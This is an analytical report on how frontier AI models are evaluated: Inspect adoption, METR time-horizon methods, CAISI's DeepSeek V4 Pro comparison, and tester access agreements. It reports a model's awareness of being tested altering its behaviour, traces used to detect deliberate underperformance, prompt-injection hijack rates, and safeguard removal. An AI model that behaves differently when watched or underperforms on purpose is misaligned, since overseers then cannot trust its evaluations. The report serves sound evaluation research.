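xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports results on AgentHarm, the test of harmful behaviour that AISI wrote with Gray Swan AI. A developer can run AgentHarm in Inspect or in its own code, so the score is not evidence of either. It does show that a test from a public institute can appear in a developer's release document whatever software the developer prefers. For the purpose of a reference standard, that may matter more than which program starts the run.

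Meta probably relied on Inspect indirectly, because Apollo, which tested its Muse Spark model, builds its new tests in Inspect. Apollo found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had yet seen, meaning that the model often recognised that it was in a test. Meta followed up and found that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them related to dangerous capabilities or launch decisions, according to its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*, Meta did some of its own testing with PropensityBench, which researchers at the university developed with Scale AI. Developers do use outside tests, but public institutes compete with universities and private firms to supply them.

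There is even less evidence about OpenAI. The Decoder mentions that Petri was also part of a collaboration between Anthropic and OpenAI, but a joint exercise does not show how OpenAI decides on its own releases. It is unclear how far OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta or the main Chinese developers rely on Inspect for such decisions. The licence lets a company use Inspect internally without telling anyone, so a company's silence is weak evidence about whether it uses Inspect.

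### Why it spreads and where it may stop

Apollo's reasons explain much of the growth so far. Each new user adds tests that others can borrow and finds bugs that others then avoid. Developers also keep changing their models and services, and a shared framework needs only one fix for each change, whereas teams with separate tools would each have to find and fix the problem themselves. On 31 October 2026, for example, UK AISI released a fix for an error that occurred with Claude models Inspect did not recognise.

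An institute that starts from nothing also has less to give up than Apollo did, because it has no old framework to replace and no tests to convert. CEPA notes that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up their own institutes since the international network was founded in 2024.

Switching to Inspect could be harder for a large developer, which may have hundreds of tests connected to its internal training systems so that staff can check a model repeatedly during training. Apollo expected its own conversion to take weeks, and a large developer could need much longer. A team preparing a release also wants to fix faults in its testing software the same day. It could edit its own copy of Inspect, but after enough edits that copy would no longer be the same program that others use. Secrecy is a smaller obstacle to using Inspect than to contributing to it. Engineers can run an unreleased model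 in Inspect on the company's own machines, but they can hardly describe that model in a public bug report.

Despite these obstacles, a developer could still keep its internal system for daily work and run one public procedure in Inspect before each release, which would take far less work than Apollo's switch.

Wide use could also make the tests easier for future models to recognise, if many testers use the same prompts and tools. Meta noted that the evaluations in which awareness of being tested affected Muse Spark's behaviour were mainly external ones with publicly available materials, and thought that this might have contributed. This evidence is only suggestive. Testers can vary the prompts, but each variation makes their results a little less comparable.

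### One program, many procedures

Two organizations that both use Inspect may not get comparable results, because users set most of the rules for testing themselves. Similarly, two companies that both keep their accounts in Excel need common accounting rules before their profits can be compared.

Evaluators set different limits on their agents. CAISI allowed DeepSeek V4 Pro 500,000 "weighted" tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified, and a million on its hacking test and on PortBench. Seah and colleagues used limits of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens in their hacking tests. The Shanghai laboratory instead stopped its agents after 75 messages. A later edition of its report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), describes a ReAct-inspired agent with a limit of 80 steps on some cyber tasks and 150 on others. Each limit may suit its purpose, but using the same general type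 of agent does not make the scores comparable. CAISI warns that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the system prompt, the scaffold and the token budget.

Sharing the code for a test does not preserve the evidence needed to check earlier results. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (Qin and Tong, 2026) examined 124 tests in one fixed version of Inspect Evals and tried to reconstruct a published claim for each, but found enough evidence for only 14. The most common obstacles were records that were not tied firmly enough to the claim and missing observations for the models being compared. Running the tests again would not have helped, because a new run cannot show what happened in the old one. This is not really a fault in Inspect, whose logs hold much of the necessary information if someone keeps them.

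Even a complete record can support different conclusions. Qin and Tong took the results of AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, and scored the same outcomes in several ways. Attacks succeeded about 21 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 27 per cent against GPT-4o mini under the published method. The figures were 32 and 20 per cent under a method that also considers whether the agent was doing its legitimate work, which reversed the ranking of the two models. Claude 3.5 had the lowest rate under both methods, at about 1 per cent. Qin and Tong regard the second method as open to dispute. Software cannot settle which method is right, so a regulator would have to specify one in advance.

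*READY or Not* (2026) presents a tool that runs on Inspect and is used to decide how much human oversight an AI agent needs. Its designers similarly treat frameworks like Inspect as a way to run and record evaluations, and add a separate analysis to work out what deployment the evidence supports.

Moonshot AI has published something closer to a reference standard, but only for checking whether other companies host its Kimi models correctly. The models are open-weight, so many companies host them, and some do so badly. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a set of checks released with Kimi K2.6. Moonshot publishes its own service's scores and the settings that produced them, such as 98.4 per cent on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, averaged over 32 runs at a temperature of 1.0. A hosting company whose copy scores much lower has reason to suspect its own setup. Moonshot had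 found that wrong settings caused a significant share of the strange scores its users reported. Running all the checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

Moonshot's checks have a fixed procedure and a stated value, which Inspect as a whole does not. However, they are not independent, because the developer chose the tests and supplied the reference scores. The published scores also have no error margins. A public institute could fix both problems by publishing its own reference scores from Inspect, with error margins. Inspect is already used widely enough for this, since UK AISI, CAISI, METR and Apollo have the software and staff who know it. For a minimum standard, the third premise requires little more than that developers be willing to run the same procedure.

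## How far results depend on the tester

A regulator who sees two different scores for the same model needs to know whether the testers alone could have caused the difference. The fourth premise of the case for public tools is that competent teams following the same procedure get about the same score. METR came close to testing this when it ran the same tasks in two programs. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much two testers' results can differ when each chooses its own tests.

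Even identical procedures give slightly different scores. Suppose two teams each run the forty hacking machines five times, using a model that has a 20 per cent chance of success on every run. Each team's average has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, so the difference between the teams has a standard error of about 4 points. A gap of up to 8 points could easily be luck, while a gap of 15 would almost certainly mean the teams had done something differently.

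### What a time horizon measures

METR sums up an agent's ability as a "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs for it, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Paid experts attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

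P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)</sup>).

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the agent's horizon, and β is how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and P is 50 per cent. An agent with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 should pass 65 per cent of one-hour tasks and 23 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human expert, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% for every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

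### The same tasks in Vivaria and Inspect

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and also moved from its own program, Vivaria, to Inspect. Some estimates changed a lot. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. It is impossible to tell from these figures alone whether the tasks or the software caused the change.

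METR therefore compared five models on the old tasks in both programs. The table gives their horizons in minutes, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) | +5% |
| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) | +34% |
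| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104–1,285) | 270 (106–1,258) | −7% |

The five models rank in the same order in both programs, and between programs some estimates rise while others fall. The intervals also overlap heavily, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. The intervals mostly show how much the estimates might change if METR had drawn different tasks, and both programs used the same ones. METR warns that the intervals overstate the variation between runs.

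A fairer check compares each model's success rate on each task in the two programs. METR did this with a paired t-test and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. If the software made no difference and the five tests were independent, two or more would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level only about 2 per cent of the time. So the software probably does affect the results, at least for those two models.

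Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon changed by 42 minutes and o3's by 16, but only o3's difference was significant. A likely explanation is that the suite has few long tasks, so a few extra successes can change a strong model's horizon a lot without changing its average success rate much.

METR attributes the two significant results to GPT-4o and o3 being somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including the prompts, and to Vivaria's scaffold eliciting slightly better performance from them. It did not find out why. The scaffold changed along with the software, so the comparison reflects the effects of both. METR also looked for tasks that behaved differently in Inspect. Only three differed significantly, and METR found no pattern when it examined the outliers. This is reassuring because a fault in Inspect would probably have broken a group of tasks.

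The two programs gave very similar results on the new suite. METR ran three models in both. GPT-4o's time horizon was 6 minutes in Vivaria and 5 in Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57, and o3's was 116 and 119. o3 had done worse in Inspect earlier, but it no longer did on the new suite.

These runs show the effects of the two changes separately for o3. Moving to Inspect lowered its horizon by 17 per cent on the old tasks and raised it by 3 per cent on the new ones. Changing the tasks raised it by 23 per cent in Vivaria and by 53 per cent in Inspect. The tasks therefore had the larger effect on o3, while for GPT-4o the two effects were closer in size. METR seems right to conclude that the new tasks and random noise caused most of the changes in its estimates and that the software caused a relatively small share.

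However, METR carried out both sets of runs. It had written Vivaria, knew the tasks well, and used the same human times throughout. Two independent teams would make more choices differently, so METR's comparison probably understates how much testers can disagree.

The horizons in the table are also long out of date as a guide to what AI can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. METR considers time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the suite it introduced in January. Vivaria and Inspect gave similar results on tasks that mostly took people minutes or hours. The scaffold may affect results more on tasks that take days, because it has more to do, such as selecting what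 the agent should remember.

### The same data and different analysts

METR publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders can redo the calculation without running any models. Outsiders' results vary even though the software, tasks and agents' attempts are the same.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the human task times, which METR treats as exactly known. METR leaves out experts' failed attempts, partly because they often failed for irrelevant reasons. Accounting for them makes the tasks look longer and raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as two experts typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 up or down. METR also estimates that using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would make human times about 25 per cent longer. These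 effects are as large as most of the differences between Vivaria and Inspect.

The rate of progress is much more stable. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. This is partly because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out. If every human time is 30 per cent too short, every horizon is too short by the same proportion, and the doubling time stays the same. An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would not cancel out, though, and METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its new suite that take eight hours or more, so it estimated the others.

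The choice of tasks can change the rate too. METR's new suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, because older models scored lower on it and newer ones higher. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which it says is natural when it updates tasks without rigid rules for choosing them. A reference standard would need such rules, or at least a set of old tasks kept in every new version.

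METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions this assumption. Fithian refitted the data for 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o's horizons of 9.2 and 6.0 minutes both lie in this range, where a small difference in ability produces a large difference in minutes. The 35 per cent drop therefore probably exaggerates how much worse GPT-4o did in Inspect.

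### Two months behind or eight

CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed about which tests to run on DeepSeek V4 Pro. In DeepSeek's own technical report, the model performed roughly as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. In CAISI's evaluation, published on 1 May 2026, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI's own scores support both conclusions, depending on which of its nine tests one looks at.

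| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Plain average of the other six | 88% | 87% | 92% |

On six tests covering science, mathematics and software repair, DeepSeek V4 was level with Opus 4.6, as DeepSeek's own figures suggested. It was 14 to 17 points behind on the other three, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of tests. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's score on one set of science questions, so a badly configured model is an unlikely explanation.

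Results also depend on how the tester weights the tests. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five subjects, and to each test within a subject. Hacking and abstract reasoning have one test each, while mathematics has three. If CAISI applied these weights to the nine tests in its table, the three on which DeepSeek V4 did worst count for half of the total. Giving hacking as much weight as mathematics is reasonable for a security institute, but someone choosing a homework assistant would weight them differently.

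The three tests may be harder to prepare for, since developers can tune a model to well-known public benchmarks, deliberately or not. They may also measure abilities in which DeepSeek V4 really is weaker. The mathematics tests could show little difference because all the models scored at least 90 per cent on them. A private set of questions matched to a public test would help distinguish these explanations.

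### How CAISI turns scores into one number

CAISI combines the tests with a simpler version of the formula that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used for safety benchmarks. It keeps each model's ability, θ<sub>i</sub>, and each task's difficulty, δ<sub>j</sub>, but drops discrimination, so it treats every task as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

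p<sub>ij</sub> = σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>).

CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well.

The formula is easier to interpret as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds of solving a task are e<sup>θ − δ</sup>. Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty δ and leaves e<sup>θ₁ − θ₂</sup>. Under this formula, the ratio between two models' odds is therefore the same on every task.

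CAISI reports ability on a scale where every extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scores 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scores 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 12.5 times higher (3<sup>460/200</sup>). If DeepSeek V4 has a 50 per cent chance on a task, GPT-5.5 should have about 93 per cent. On a harder task where DeepSeek V4 has 10 per cent, GPT-5.5 should have 58 per cent. On an easy task where DeepSeek V4 has 90 per cent, GPT-5.5 should have 99 per cent, so easy tests make the two models look similar.

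The figure of 12.5 is approximate. CAISI gives each score a margin of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the gap is 460 plus or minus about 40 points, and the odds are between 10 and 16 times higher. The description of the scale also seems to be rounded. In their later assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI described a similar scale on which 400 points multiply the odds by ten. On that scale, a gap of 460 points would multiply the odds by about 14.

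Calculating this ratio from the published percentages gives a smaller number, because averaging over tasks of different difficulty shrinks it. On the hacking test, 71 per cent against 32 per cent gives an odds ratio of only about five. If DeepSeek V4 had a 90 per cent chance of success on each task in half of a test and a 10 per cent chance on each of the rest, it would average 50 per cent. With odds 12.5 times higher on every task, GPT-5.5 would average 79 per cent, and the odds ratio calculated from the two averages would be less than four.

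Averaging may not explain everything, however. On SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repair, scores of 81 and 74 per cent give an odds ratio of only 1.5. Either most of its tasks are so easy or so hard that both models nearly always get the same result, or DeepSeek V4 is closer to GPT-5.5 at software repair than at hacking. A scale with a single ability for each model can't show the second possibility. CAISI also partly estimated DeepSeek V4's hacking score, using the statistical model and a subset of the results.

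### Objections to the comparison

CAISI fixed its suite before seeing the results, so it could not have dropped the tests on which DeepSeek V4 did well. Fixing the suite early protects less against a biased initial choice of tests, because an institute that knew American models were good at hacking could commit to a suite full of hacking tests.

Critics also object that outsiders can't run the private tests. A commenter called ollin on the forum Hacker News read the results in two ways. One was that DeepSeek had tuned its model well for public benchmarks but the model was weaker on unseen tasks. The less charitable one was that the US government had found American models to be best on tests only it could run. The commenter would not have been surprised if a Chinese institute had reached the opposite conclusion.

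The second reading is slightly overstated. Of the three tests, only PortBench is both private and CAISI's own. The semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles come from a non-profit, the ARC Prize Foundation, and CAISI took its hacking challenges from a university platform. The suite also includes FrontierScience, which OpenAI wrote. DeepSeek V4 scored slightly higher on it than Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

But the same comment identifies a bias that is hard to rule out. A tester who looks for bugs whenever a favoured model does badly, but accepts a rival's low score without checking, will bias the comparison without falsifying anything. Guarding against this would take the logs, including those of abandoned runs, or a rule that every model gets the same number of debugging hours, because publishing the tasks would not reveal the bias.

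The official presentation of CAISI's results gives critics some reason to be suspicious. NIST's September 2025 announcement of an earlier evaluation, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quoted the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that the results showed "American AI dominates".

UK AISI, a second public tester, has evaluated the same model. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found DeepSeek V4 Pro comparable on short hacking tasks to Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. In simulated network attacks, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and had not been among the best models at hacking. UK AISI regards the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. The evaluation covers only hacking, and Britain is hardly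 neutral between the United States and China. Even so, UK AISI used its own tasks and also found a lag of more than two months.

The cost comparison is easier to criticise. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than that model on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. Excluding expensive American models makes American models look cheaper. UK AISI chose Opus 4.5 because its hacking ability was similar to DeepSeek V4's, and counted only tasks that both models always solved. Those tasks cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5, about 45 times the $0.28 they cost with DeepSeek V4.

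Both figures can be right. A buyer can use CAISI's to see what the closest cheap American substitute would cost, and a defender can use UK AISI's to see how cheaply an attacker could get a certain level of ability. To its credit, CAISI reported DeepSeek V4 as the cheaper model on most tests, after finding in 2025 that an American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best.

### Why developers may stay ahead on elicitation

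Testers can agree on the tasks and the scoring rule and still disagree about how much elicitation is enough. A success proves that the model can do the task, but after a failure there is always another prompt to try. Vivaria's scaffold seems to have got better performance from two models, and differences in elicitation probably explain why CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers'.

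Developers have several advantages over outside testers. They know which tools and prompt formats the model was trained with. They can start testing months before release, while METR typically completes its whole process within one or two weeks of starting work on a model. They can also train the model further or remove its safeguards, which outsiders can do only with the developer's help unless the weights are public. Even with the open-weight DeepSeek V4, CAISI relied on the developer's recommended settings for the system prompt, the temperature and the amount of reasoning.

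Some evidence suggests that developers have only a small advantage in testing their own models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's default scaffolds with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. One of METR's scaffolds is a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Another, called Triframe, adds an adviser that suggests a strategy before each action. Neither company's agent appeared to outperform METR's defaults in measurements of the time horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. But the test covered only two models and mostly software tasks. Any tester can also use Claude Code and Codex, and developers may have better private methods for bringing out dangerous abilities.

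UK AISI says it did no model-specific elicitation on the open-weight models and probably underestimated them slightly. To check whether a larger budget would change its conclusion, it raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks instead of 70. Each open model still matched the same closed ones. METR's ranking of five models also held when the software changed. Comparisons between models may therefore be more robust than the scores themselves, but a regulator needs the score to judge whether a model is dangerous.

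The two purposes can also conflict. To make scores comparable, CAISI used the same simple agent for every model in its agent tests and controlled the budgets. But a common scaffold understates the ability of whichever model it suits least. A tester looking for the most a model can do should adapt the scaffold to each model, and then part of any difference in scores comes from how hard the tester worked on each. If a public institute published both scores for a model, readers could see roughly how much elicitation raised the score.

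### What a tester would have to publish

Official guidance on this is recent. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI's request for comments on its 2026 draft guidance, described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) identifies three stages in the draft: choosing the tests, running them, and analysing the results. Testers can diverge at every stage. DeepSeek and CAISI chose different tests, METR's two programs ran the same tests differently, and METR's critics analysed the same runs differently.

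A result can serve as a reference only if another team can repeat it and find out why its own score differs. That requires the tester to publish the scaffold as working code, with the prompts and the exact framework version. Naming "Inspect's ReAct agent" is a good start, but it doesn't identify the exact code because Inspect changes several times a month. The tester should also report how much it tuned the scaffold and on which tasks. METR tunes on a small development set and measures on a separate, larger set, so that it doesn't fit the scaffold to the test. NAAIMES (2026) likewise makes elicitation experiments a separate part of the evaluation protocol.

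Testers need to report more about the token budget than a single limit. UK AISI's graph for its simulated network shows how many steps each model completed as it used more tokens, up to 100 million. Such a curve shows whether a model was still making progress when the tester stopped it, in which case its score depends partly on the limit. Testers also have to explain how they counted tokens, since CAISI's limits are in weighted tokens and UK AISI's account of its test mentions no weighting.

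Scores depend on whether testers count refusals as attempts. DeepSeek V4 occasionally refused a hacking task, and UK AISI retried until it complied. This is a sensible way to measure ability, because a criminal would do the same. A team that counted each refusal as a failed attempt would report a lower score for the same model, though both teams could say they had allowed five attempts.

Publishing logs for every run would settle many of these disputes without new tests. METR's published data let Fithian and ErnestScribbler show which of its conclusions depend on how the data are analysed, and CAISI could allow the same scrutiny by releasing the result for every public task. Transcripts of private tasks are harder to release because they can give away the answers. A tester could still publish a pass or fail and the number of tokens used for each numbered task, and let an outside auditor read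 the transcripts.

On this evidence, the fourth premise is plausible for a minimum standard if the procedure fixes the tasks, scaffold, budget and scoring. It is less plausible at the frontier, where testers have to depart from a fixed procedure to elicit capabilities well. But METR's comparison involved one organisation, and CAISI and DeepSeek never tried to follow a common procedure, so neither case tests the premise directly.

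Several institutes could test this directly and fairly cheaply by taking the same open-weight model and written procedure, running the forty machines without consulting one another, and publishing their scores. NIST has described statistical models that divide the variation in benchmark results among its sources, and such a model could include the tester as a source. The spread in the institutes' scores would show how large a shortfall a regulator could reasonably hold against a provider. If those scores differed by 15 points, a provider that fell 10 points short of the reference might have done nothing wrong.

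## Access to the models being tested

Anyone can download Inspect, but someone else has to supply the model it tests. When a university tests a closed model on the forty hacking machines, it sends every prompt to the developer's computers, which return a reply. The developer decides whether the university gets an account, which version of the model replies, and whether a filter checks the replies before they are sent. The fifth premise of the case for public tools is that an institute can keep working without the developers' permission or money. Whether it can work without their permission depends on how much access a good test requires.

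### Levels of access

A developer can grant some kinds of access and refuse others.

| Access | What a tester can find out in the hacking example | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary customer can get the model to do | What it could do for someone who got round the safeguards |
| Early access before release | The same, in time for the developer to delay the release | Changes the developer makes after the test |
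| Version without safeguards | How many machines the model can break into when nothing stops it | How well the safeguards work |
| Reasoning traces | Whether the model lacked the skill, suspected a test or held back | Reasoning it did not write down |
| Weights | What further training brings out, and what happens inside the model | What the developer's better scaffolds might add |
| Internal models | What the developer's own staff can already do with AI | Any model the developer does not mention |

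Safeguards can sharply lower a capability score because an agent may encounter them many times in one exercise. Suppose a filter blocks 2 per cent of commands and a single block ends the attempt. An agent that needs a hundred commands gets through with a probability of 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 13 per cent. A model that could solve half of the exercises without the filter would then score below 7 per cent. That score is a fair estimate of what a casual user would achieve, but it greatly understates what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model and no filter. According to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026), CAISI studies models with reduced or removed safeguards for this reason. To measure how much protection the safeguards give, a tester needs access to the model both with and without them.

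Early access lets findings affect the decision to release a model, but the tester may get an unfinished version. If the developer then trains the model for another two weeks, the score is for a version that is never released.

Reasoning traces are the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Commercial services often show customers only a summary. Evaluators with the full text can look for signs that a model is failing on purpose, or that it has recognised that it is being tested, as Meta's Muse Spark often did when Apollo tested it. This evidence is imperfect because a trace may omit some of what influences the answer.

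A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. An institute with the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests, examine its internal signals, and run private tests without revealing them to the developer. It can also repeat a test two years later, even if the developer has withdrawn the model from sale. Developers of closed models have good reason not to share their weights, because they could not recall a leaked copy.

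Developers also use models internally before selling them, or without ever selling them. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that a model can cause harm even if it never reaches a customer, and that audits should cover internal use as well. These models are the hardest for an institute to access because it cannot request a model it does not know exists.

### What the voluntary agreements contain

AISI and CAISI get their access to closed models through voluntary agreements. Contracts of this kind are usually bespoke, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that the public rarely sees the terms. The British government did publish one, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). (DSIT is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which runs AISI.)

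Under the memorandum, Google DeepMind gives AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and exchanges technical information with it, including signs that AI progress is speeding up. The arrangement lasts 36 months, creates no financial commitments and is not legally binding. The memorandum does not define priority technical access. It does not specify how many days before a release AISI gets access or who may publish test results, and it does not mention versions without safeguards. Google DeepMind could therefore probably meet the terms by providing only a fully safeguarded model the day before launch.

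The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, published the same day, describes a research agreement that includes shared access to data and ideas. The first two topics are monitoring models' written reasoning and the effect of AI on the economy. Google DeepMind (2025) adds that it will share proprietary models for this research. The agreement provides for joint publications, but neither announcement mentions a right for AISI to publish an unwelcome score for Gemini.

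The American agreements cover more companies. CAISI announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* lists the purposes as evaluations before release and targeted research. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* also mentions assessments after release.

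Some of this testing takes place in classified environments, Nextgov reported. Secrecy is appropriate for work on weapons, and it may persuade a company to share a model version that it would never give to a university. But outsiders may not learn what CAISI found, and they can't calibrate their own tests without seeing its scores.

### The White House request of September 2026

In September 2026, AISI temporarily lost access to new American models. On the 9th, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had excluded AISI from pre-release testing for the first time. Two weeks later, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), drawing on reporting by Politico, explained that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new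 models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The administration then let developers give AISI early access again, according to a report first published in the Telegraph on 11 October and carried in the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the newspaper reports of its start and its end. Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, so the real gap was probably at least a month.

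The fifth premise mentions only the developers' permission, but here a foreign government was the obstacle. It was not an isolated intervention. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) had described the administration dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A more generous agreement between AISI and Anthropic would not have helped much, because Anthropic would still have had to choose between its British partner and its own government. A British law compelling access would have made that choice harder without removing it.

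Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer count on privileged access and should put more of its effort into other work, such as making Inspect the industry standard and helping British testing firms grow. This is a sensible precaution, but it would leave AISI with a smaller part in testing the newest models, for which independent scores are scarcest.

### Models that anyone can test

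None of this applies to open-weight models. An institute can download GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, remove the safeguards by training it further and publish whatever it finds, all without telling the developer.

Testing a model even a few days before its weights are released can limit which tests evaluators can run. UK AISI and CAISI had to leave out some of their tests of Kimi K3 because they did not yet have the weights and depended on how the model was hosted.

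An institute that could test only open models would see new abilities late. For hacking, the delay is four to seven months, according to the AI Security Institute's figures. A regulator who waited for an open model with similar abilities would learn what a dangerous closed model could do only after customers had been using it for about half a year.

Open models are enough for a minimum standard, since providers can run the procedure on their closed models themselves. This half of the fifth premise therefore holds there, as long as someone keeps releasing capable open models. It fails at the frontier, where AISI needs consent from the company and, since September, from the US government.

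### What the EU Code promises evaluators

The EU Code of Practice is more specific than any of the published agreements. Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists what signatory providers must give their evaluation teams, and Appendix 3.5 extends the list to independent external evaluators.

Evaluators must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They may also need its activations (the internal signals it produces as it runs) and the raw scores it uses to choose each word. A provider can supply these without handing over the weights.

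The provider shares the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results, as appropriate for the risk and the method. Earlier results let an outside team check its own setup.

The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable testing period for most risks and methods. That is at least four weeks, while METR typically finishes its whole process within one or two. The extra time matters most for elicitation, because testers can use it to improve the scaffold.

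The provider must also fund enough computing power for long tests and repeat runs, and enough engineering support to find the bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is.

Another rule protects private tests by barring providers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an external evaluator's runs without the evaluator's express permission. Evaluators still have to trust providers, since a breach would be hard to detect, but the rule gives regulators a commitment to ask providers about.

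In return, external evaluators must know the risk in question, have experience of testing models, keep their systems secure and protect commercial secrets.

These terms are good for whichever evaluator the provider appoints. They give no institute a right to be that evaluator. AISI could offer its services to a provider and hear nothing back. (The Commission has its own power to demand access, but AISI cannot use it.)

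A provider can also avoid outside testing in two ways. One is an exception for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, a company can release a smaller version of its main model without an outside test if it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the new model scores no higher on light benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, and no known difference would materially raise the risk. This is reasonable for minor releases. But a model qualifies as a reference if it was on the market before the Code came out and there is no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable, so the reference model may never have had an outside test either.

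The other exception is for a provider that searches early and finds no suitable evaluator. The Code's example is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, providers could end up using this exception often. A public institute with spare staff would make the exception harder to claim.

The guarantee is also weak for models that a company uses only in-house. External evaluation is part of the full risk assessment, which a provider must complete at least before it puts a model on the market. During development, lighter tests at chosen points can be enough, and these do not have to meet the terms in the appendices.

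### Can an institute afford to offend developers?

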